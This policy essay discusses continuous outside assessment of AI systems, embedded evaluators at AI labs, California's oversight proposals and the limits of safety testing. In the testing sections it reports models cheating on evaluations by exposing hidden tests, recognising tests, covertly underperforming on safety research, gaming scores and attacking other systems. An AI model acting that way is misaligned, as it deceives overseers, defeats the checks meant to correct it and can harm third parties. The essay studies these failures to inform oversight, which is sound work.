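An assessor who visits a developer every few years can read its procedures and sample its records, but has little chance to watch staff decide under pressure whether to release a model. Under continuous assessment, outside assessors keep their access to the developer's models and records after the first approval and test new evidence as it arrives. The approval stands only while current evidence supports it, so a regulator can limit or suspend it if the evidence weakens, without waiting for an expiry date.

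### Why periodic reviews can come too late

A fault that appears at a random point between two annual audits will be six months old, on average, when the next audit starts. With monthly checks, the average falls to about two weeks. But checking more often doesn't help if none of the tests can detect the fault.

Short visits also limit what assessors can test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Assessors who already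 had access and knew the developer's systems could start while the model was still in training.

Some harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, also happens before a review timed to a product launch would begin. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, speak directly to staff and check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments.

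Under continuous assessment, missing evidence also counts against the developer. A developer with an ordinary certificate can generally keep selling its product until the certificate expires or somebody finds a fault, but one under continuous assessment has to keep supplying evidence. In the earlier example of the weakened monitor, the approval would have lost part of its support even though nobody had seen the new model misbehave.

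### What a continuous approval needs

The assessor needs access to the models employees use, including unreleased ones, along with training records, test results, incident reports and the monitors' alarms. It also needs to talk to employees in private, because records contain only what somebody chose to write down.

The regulator then has to specify which events reopen the assessment. These include notice of a significant change, a serious incident, a new way around a safeguard, a measurement that crosses its limit, and a break in the supply of data. The EU's Code of Practice has similar triggers, but under this arrangement an outside assessor would do the reassessment instead of the developer, and could start without the developer's agreement.

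A reopened assessment needs a deadline, or a doubtful approval could stay in force for months. The rules must also specify what happens if the assessor misses it. When an assessor is overworked, letting the developer go ahead after the deadline will let unsafe changes through, but making the developer wait can delay a good product. A regulator could let safety repairs go ahead by default and make new capabilities wait until the assessor decides.

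Finally, the regulator needs responses that fit the size of the problem. In the Fable 5 episode, every customer lost the model after researchers found one way around its safeguards. With finer controls, a regulator could first remove a single tool, exclude one use or require closer monitoring, and reserve suspension for serious cases. It could also state in advance what evidence would restore full approval, so the developer would know what to fix.

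### Continuous monitoring of cloud services

The US government has used a system like this for cloud computing since 2011. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an independent assessor tests a cloud service's security, and a federal agency then authorises its use. The provider must keep supplying evidence to stay authorised.

Under FedRAMP's long-standing rules, the provider scans its systems for known vulnerabilities at least once a month and reports those it has not yet repaired. It has 30 days to repair a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low-risk one. An independent assessor retests some of the security controls each year. If the provider falls behind, officials can demand an explanation, then a corrective action plan, and can eventually suspend or revoke the authorisation.

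FedRAMP used to require advance approval for significant changes. Under rules it introduced in 2025, providers only have to notify agencies of most changes, and the timing depends on the type of change. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from FedRAMP.

| Type of change | What the 2025 rules require | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Adding newly reported phrases to an existing filter |
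| Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after the change | Retraining on recent data by the same method |
| Transformative | First notice 30 business days before the change, final plans 10 business days before, and a report afterwards | Replacing the underlying model, or giving an agent a new tool |
| Change of security category | A new assessment | Extending a scheduling assistant to medical advice |

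The provider classifies the change, so a company may call a large change a small one, as it may with the EU's "substantial modification". But the mistake may be easier to catch under FedRAMP, because agencies learn of an adaptive change within ten business days and can object to its classification. Providers must also let agencies opt out of a transformative change where feasible. A similar rule could let the hospital in CERRE's example keep the old surgical risk scores until it had tested the new ones with its other systems.

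FedRAMP began a larger redesign, called 20x, in March 2025. Providers show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", as far as possible through repeated automated checks, instead of writing long descriptions of their controls. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported in August 2025 that it had authorised 114 services so far that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. Most of the 114 authorisations came through the older route as officials cleared a backlog, so they are weak evidence about 20x. The total also does not measure whether agencies' data became more or less secure.

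An AI regulator could copy FedRAMP's notices and deadlines more easily than its scans. A vulnerability scanner compares software with a public catalogue of known flaws, and no comparable catalogue covers the ways a language model might deceive its users. Usama and Qadir's leakage test comes closer to an automatic check, but only for narrow decisions.

### One update from notice to decision

Suppose a county uses an AI assistant to help residents draft applications for public benefits. The vendor has approval for all types of application, and an outside assessor has permanent access to the system. One condition of the approval is that the assistant may leave out required information in no more than 12 of 300 test applications for disability benefits. (All the details are invented, and the days are working days.)

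On day 0, the vendor gives notice that it will replace the underlying model in 30 days. The assessor already has the old version and a set of past cases that the vendor has never seen, so it can start comparing the two versions the next day. The new model is more accurate overall, but it leaves out required information in 27 of 300 disability applications, compared with 9 for the old model.

The assessor has to report a provisional finding by day 10. It finds that the new model fails the condition for disability benefits but meets the conditions for every other type of application. The regulator narrows the approval, so the vendor may install the new model for the other applications as planned but has to keep the old one for disability benefits.

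The vendor adjusts the new model and resubmits it on day 16. The assessor tests it on 300 fresh disability cases, because the vendor has learned about the failures in the first set. The assessor also repeats the other tests, since the repair may have changed more than the vendor intended. This time the model leaves out information in 8 of the 300 cases, and on day 24 the regulator restores the full approval.

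With eight failures in 300, the true failure rate could still be somewhat above 4%, the rate the pass mark represents. The regulator therefore requires the vendor to report failures weekly for the first two months. If the rate rises above the limit, the assessment reopens and the county returns to the old model for those applications.

This worked because the approval divided neatly by type of application. A regulator would find it harder to narrow an approval for a general-purpose assistant, whose users can ask the same question in many forms.

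### How much an assessor has to take on trust

Continuous access is of limited use if the developer decides what the assessor sees. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much assurance an audit provides. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent AI audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches present practice, in which outsiders run limited tests with restricted access to the model, while Level 4 would give enough assurance to support a treaty between states.

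A Level 1 audit, the lowest level, examines a system for a limited time. At Level 4, the highest, auditors work continuously and use methods that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive them. Suppose a developer gives the auditor a safer version of a system than the one its employees use. A Level 1 auditor might never notice, but a Level 4 auditor would need a way to check independently whether the two are the same. Higher levels also require more non-public information, and the proposal calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as individual systems.

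The levels measure how far people can rely on an audit's conclusion, not how safe the model is, so a Level 4 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. A regulator could match the audit to the risk, asking for more than Level 1 only where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Six days later Anthropic appointed its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, but had not yet settled many details of the arrangement.

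Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is more specific. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR had less freedom at OpenAI in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval from the company's communications and legal team to publish (METR, 2026).

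OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator and developer | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
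| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine their developer's controls | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | One report, which cannot include results on internal-only models |
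| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements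 over time.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But thezvi reports that Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm, so in both cases readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

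thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, through its work at Anthropic, has already found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

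A continuous regime is meant to bring out disagreements like this, but METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. That delay is longer than the 90-day review in the earlier example. METR received its employee-like access only in the autumn, so later assessments may be faster. The finding also had no automatic effect. Under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have made public, evaluators can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run or a release.

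### California's proposal for mandatory oversight

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California released on 18 November 2026, recommends new state oversight of AI companies. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the report with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and independent organisations would test and verify their systems throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

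CalMatters reports that the state would license the assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, which would give assessors reason to reopen their work sooner. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

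The proposals need legislation, which can be introduced no earlier than 7 December. The laws on AI auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September do not make audits a condition of doing business in the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention continuous testing. The report also covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not apply to a hiring system that began to reject qualified applicants after an update.

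An emergency shutdown makes sense when an agent is attacking other companies' computers. If a model has only failed a test, shutting it down could do more harm than the fault itself, especially if hospitals or businesses depend on it. California would need milder measures for such cases, like the partial restriction in the county example.

### Cost, confidentiality and closeness

Permanent assessors take a lot of staff time. If each of the six members of METR's team at Anthropic works 220 days a year, the team will use 1,320 assessor-days, nearly twice the 720 needed to review twelve releases of one product in the earlier example. Six people may still be too few for a large developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team of six cannot audit a frontier laboratory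 and will spend most of its time keeping up with the laboratory's documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He still prefers METR's access to none. Krell's company works in AI security, so it may benefit from more demand for audits.

Supporters can reply that only the most capable models need people on site. A company that sells appointment-booking software could send automated reports and deal with an outside assessor only when a measurement crossed its limit. The cost for a frontier developer is also small compared with the investments that Anthropic and Accenture have announced. Even with funding, however, training assessors takes time, and NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

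Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because the information that shows how dangerous a model is may also help competitors to build one. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about much of the underlying evidence.

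In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on this kind of trust. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators can't simply verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because the science is too young to have settled methods for measuring it. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop those methods. On this view, confidential access may improve oversight of one company while slowing work on standards for all of them.

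A regulator could receive the full findings even if the public couldn't. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see the evidence. A state regulator would be further removed from the company, but it would have to protect the material from theft.

Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from speaking. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. A regulator could counter this by legally protecting anyone who speaks to an authorised assessor.

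Assessors who share an office with a developer's staff for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The California report suggests that state officials might assign assessors so that a company could not replace a critical one. A regulator could also rotate the assessors, though this would remove people who know the developer's systems well.

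METR has so far been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR wider access that autumn. But that review did not prevent Anthropic from releasing a model. Nobody has yet seen whether an embedded evaluator would call for suspending a profitable model, or whether the developer would let the evaluator stay afterwards.

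## The case against issuing safety certificates at all

Reviews of new versions, change plans, approved processes and permanent assessors all rely on tests to show how a system will behave in use. Critics of certification argue that current tests cannot show this, at least for the most capable models. If so, a developer could renew its certificate every month without making the certificate more reliable, because each renewal would rest on the same kind of evidence. Some critics would instead let developers release their systems and hold them responsible for any harm, while others would withhold permission to release them until better evidence exists.

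### What a passed test leaves open

OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Developers rely on a limited set of tests and observations, and OpenAI treats how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations as an open research question.

Part of the gap is statistical. By the same calculation as in the leakage audit, 300 random tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. At 100,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the assessor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Running that many tests may be feasible for short questions with clear answers, but not for tasks that take an AI agent several hours.

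These calculations also assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR in September 2026 that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who works on AI evaluation, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it, then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

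Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, measured how far a test can differ from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A certificate based on this test would have made the models look less safe than they were, but another test could err in the opposite direction. Repeating the test would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. The researchers caution that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

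### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this from a model's results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

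METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
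|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under two of the three scoring rules. The regulator could avoid disputes by fixing the scoring rule in advance, but it would still have to choose one. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate the danger from an agent that breaks rules to reach a goal, because finding a way into the hidden tests takes skill.

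METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. The failed measurement therefore left METR more dependent on evidence from the developer.

Other models cheat too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

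### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that somebody is testing it. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of cases in real use. Their success depended more on what they thought was being tested than on whether they recognised the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it concerned resistance to planted malicious instructions, which a model is supposed to ignore.

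*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

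These results measure what models can recognise when asked, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. However, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

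More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that a newer model may easily identify a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation. An assessor would then have to replace the tests each time it renewed the certificate, and it might not know when they had stopped working, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company is making its tests more realistic, but also keeps arguments for safety that do not depend on them.

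The most serious problem for certification is that good results can become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra pursued a high score at the expense of the task in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for the worst model. The score alone doesn't show whether OpenAI trained its model better or the model recognised the tests, and a monthly certificate based on the same tests wouldn't show this either.

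METR thinks that checking for concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide. This is a reason to keep assessors inside the company. It would be a reason to abolish certificates only if even those assessors could not tell good behaviour from successful concealment.

### Relying on disclosure, commitments and the courts

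One response is to stop asking regulators to predict whether a model is safe. Dean Ball takes this view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026). He opposes government safety standards for frontier developers for now because he doubts officials could design good ones and thinks a bad attempt would probably reduce safety. He also expects advanced AI itself to change which standards are possible and desirable.

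Ball would instead have developers disclose their safety policies and pay private auditors to check that the developers follow them, much as accountants check company finances. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if the auditor doesn't know how well those tests predict behaviour. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in lighter rules.

President Trump has also favoured voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

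- **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that staff correct any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent board committee** to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes what they reveal.

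The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both honor their commitments while their auditors examined very different things. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Trump presented the agreement as a success for self-regulation, telling reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

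California's suit against OpenAI tests what courts can do when such self-policing fails. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading consumers about its safety testing and creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order safer testing and development and make OpenAI pay for its violations.

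California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta compares AI with cars and toys, whose makers must not build or test dangerous products without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on California's claims.

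A court can examine what a company did and what resulted, so it does not need a test that predicts every future failure. It can also consider harm during training or testing, which a certificate for release would not cover. But someone has to discover the harm first. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Voluntary reporting makes it easier for a company to keep an incident quiet, so liability works better alongside mandatory incident reports.

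### Withholding permission until the evidence improves

Others who share these doubts about testing favor the opposite policy. They argue that if nobody can show a powerful model is safe, its developer should not go ahead. In November 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, called on developers to "back off". He was reacting to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without openly refusing it.

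Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI's researchers first noticed the underperformance while using the model, and that the company's monitors had not flagged it as misbehaviour. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was acting strategically. Soares concluded from the surprise that developers do not understand what happens inside their models and should not yet let AI systems improve their successors in a continuing loop. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi objects to repairing each fault as it appears, because the repairs may leave the underlying cause in place and make the next fault harder to see.

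OpenAI accepts a milder version of this argument. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes the company as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This supports slowing down, whereas Soares wants developers to stop before a particular step.

A regulator that relies on liability leaves the public exposed to the risk while researchers look for better tests, whereas one that withholds permission may deprive developers and their customers of a safe product. Withholding permission is easier to defend for a model that could help carry out a major cyberattack than for software that books appointments. The regulator would also have to specify what evidence would be enough to grant permission, because otherwise a temporary refusal could become a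 permanent ban.

### How well the replies work

Developers will decide whether to release models even if nobody issues certificates, and they will use many of the same tests. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. An outside assessor may also find faults that the developer missed. This is a good reason for independent testing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to certificates, because a regulator could publish the findings without certifying anything. A certificate could do harm if customers skipped their own tests because of it. The argument for testing also doesn't answer Soares, who would stop the developer as well.

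A narrow certificate answers more of the objection. A certificate for the county benefits assistant described earlier could state that a named version left out required information in 8 of 300 disability applications. One for GPT-5.6 Sol could give all three time horizons and explain how METR scored the cheating. Such certificates would be accurate even if the tests predicted little.

The regulator would still have to infer from those results whether the product was safe enough to use. That inference is much more reasonable for software like IMVARIA's lung-disease program, which analyses the same kind of scan in a test as in a hospital, than for an agent that can choose among many tools and may recognise an artificial task. A narrow certificate therefore addresses the complaint that certificates claim too much, but it justifies an approval only when the tests closely resemble real use.

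Some evidence suggests that imperfect tests are still useful. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use, even though the test understated how well they all behaved. In July, OpenAI reported that improving a model's results on tests based on real incidents had led to safer behaviour in use. A regulator could use tests like these to check that a new version was no worse than the old one. But both findings come from the developer, and the comparison would mislead if the new version were better at recognising the test.

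Supporters of certificates also point out that liability acts only after the harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and the state sued four months later. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but compensation cannot undo a disaster. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single event that could kill more than 50 people, according to CalMatters. For risks on that scale, liability alone is not enough, although that does not make the tests behind certificates more reliable. Liability is a better substitute for a certificate when money can repair most of the damage, as it might when a faulty hiring system rejects a job applicant, provided the applicant can find out what happened.

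## Whether an approval should lapse when better safeguards appear

A regulator that issues approvals also has to decide when they end. This is hardest when an approved system still works as it did when it was approved, but other developers have since found better ways to make such systems safe. Companies could hardly plan a product around an approval that lapsed with every such improvement, but outdated safeguards could stay in use for years if approvals never lapsed.

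### Surpassed and refuted safeguards

A safeguard is surpassed when a better one appears but the old one still works as well as the assessor found. It is refuted when new evidence shows that it works less well than the assessor found.

Anthropic reported an example of refuted evidence after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its audits before release had not revealed that the models had such severe faults. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. If an assessor had approved one of these models based on the earlier audit, the incidents would have undermined the approval even though nobody had changed the model. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated published defences that did well in their original tests, so regulators should expect more evidence to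 be refuted.

When a better safeguard appears, the evidence for the existing approval still holds, so the regulator only has to decide how much safety the law requires. If the existing safeguard turns out to work less well than believed, the regulator no longer knows whether the system meets the standard it was approved under. New tests may still show that the approval is justified. For example, if an assessor believed that a filter missed 2% of harmful requests and new tests show that it misses 2.5%, the filter still meets a limit of 3%.

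### A fixed limit or the state of the art

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot's filter to miss at most 3% of the harmful requests in an agreed test. The approved filter misses 2%. A year later, another company starts selling a filter that misses 0.5%. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Fixed limit of 3% | Duty to follow the state of the art |
|---|---|---|
| The approved filter misses 2%, and nothing better is available | Passes | Passes |
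| A filter that misses 0.5% goes on sale | Passes | May fail |
| New tests show that the approved filter misses 8% | Fails | Probably fails |

The EU's AI Act contains the second kind of standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 8*, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text of 27 July in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows.

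Taking the state of the art into account does not necessarily mean matching it, and a filter that one company announced last month is probably not yet "generally acknowledged". Article 8 also does not specify whether the provider should consider the state of the art only once, when it puts the system on the market, or for as long as people use the system. EU product law usually judges a product by the rules in force when it went on sale, and under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. On that approach, the chatbot with the 2% filter could keep its approval until something else required a new assessment.

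The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent applies its state-of-the-art test for safeguards when a system is placed on the market or put into service. The safeguards must also be able to correct observed or reported misuse, including ways around the filter. A provider therefore has a fairly clear duty to act when it learns of a bypass, but its duty is much less clear when it learns only that a competitor has a better filter.

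Companies can plan around a fixed limit, and an assessor can test against it. But a limit that seemed strict in 2026 may be far too lenient by 2029, and the regulator has to notice and change it. A standard tied to the best available safeguards doesn't need a new rule each time they improve, but it lets one company affect the approvals of all the others. A developer that released an excellent filter and refused to license it could put its competitors in breach even if they had changed nothing. A regulator could avoid this by setting a fixed limit and lowering it on dates announced in advance, once several suppliers can meet the new limit.

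### When replacing a working filter makes things worse

The comparison so far assumes that the new filter works as well in the chatbot as it did in tests. It might not, because updates can have side effects unrelated to their purpose.

Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. The old filter misses 200 of them and the new one should miss 50. But there is some chance, p, that the new filter conflicts with the rest of the system and misses 10%, or 1,000 a month. If nobody notices the conflict, the expected number of misses each month is

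50(1 − p) + 1,000p = 50 + 950p

This is lower than 200 only if p is below about 16%. If a provider thinks a conflict is more likely than that, it would do better to keep the old filter, even though the new one is four times as good in tests.

The answer changes if the provider can find and repair a conflict quickly. If this takes one month, even in the bad case the new filter misses 1,000 requests in the first month and 50 in each of the next eleven, for a yearly total of 1,550, compared with 2,400 for the old filter. A regulator that wants providers to adopt better safeguards should therefore care as much about their monitoring as about the new filter's test score. This calculation treats all missed requests as equally harmful, which is a bad assumption if one of them could contribute to a disaster. It also ignores harmless requests that the new filter wrongly blocks.

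### Four legal tools

Legislators have four main ways of dealing with products that are already in use when standards or knowledge change.

| Tool | Effect on an old system | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The approval ends on a known date unless the system passes a new assessment | Surpassed safeguards |
| Exemption for systems already on the market | The system stays outside the new rules, often until somebody changes it | New rules that would otherwise disrupt existing services |
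| Mandatory fix | The system may stay in use only with a specified repair | Refuted safeguards with a known repair |
| Withdrawal or recall | Sales stop, or customers also have to stop using the system | Refuted safeguards without a repair |

An expiry date, such as the four- or five-year limit on European certificates, requires a system to be reviewed again even if nobody has found a fault. This suits safeguards that improve gradually, but it is too slow when attackers have just got past a filter. It can also require a costly assessment when nothing relevant has changed.

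A mandatory fix keeps the approval in place but adds a condition. Withdrawal is more drastic. Under the AI Act, a withdrawal keeps further copies from reaching the market, while a recall means that copies customers already have are returned, taken out of service or disabled. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the old filter turned out to miss 8% of harmful requests, a provider under that duty could replace the filter instead of abandoning the product.

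Exemptions work in the opposite direction from the other three tools, because they protect an old system from new requirements.

### How Article 111 can discourage improvement

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market. The original version, reproduced in *Article 111, EU AI Act*, covered systems that went on the market or into service before 2 August 2026. When legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, it was unclear whether this date would move too. While the change was still pending, Slaughter and May warned that systems launched between the old and new starting dates would not get the exemption.

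The text the EU adopted in July 2026 closed this gap. The exemption now covers systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start to apply, but a system still loses it if its design changes significantly after that date.

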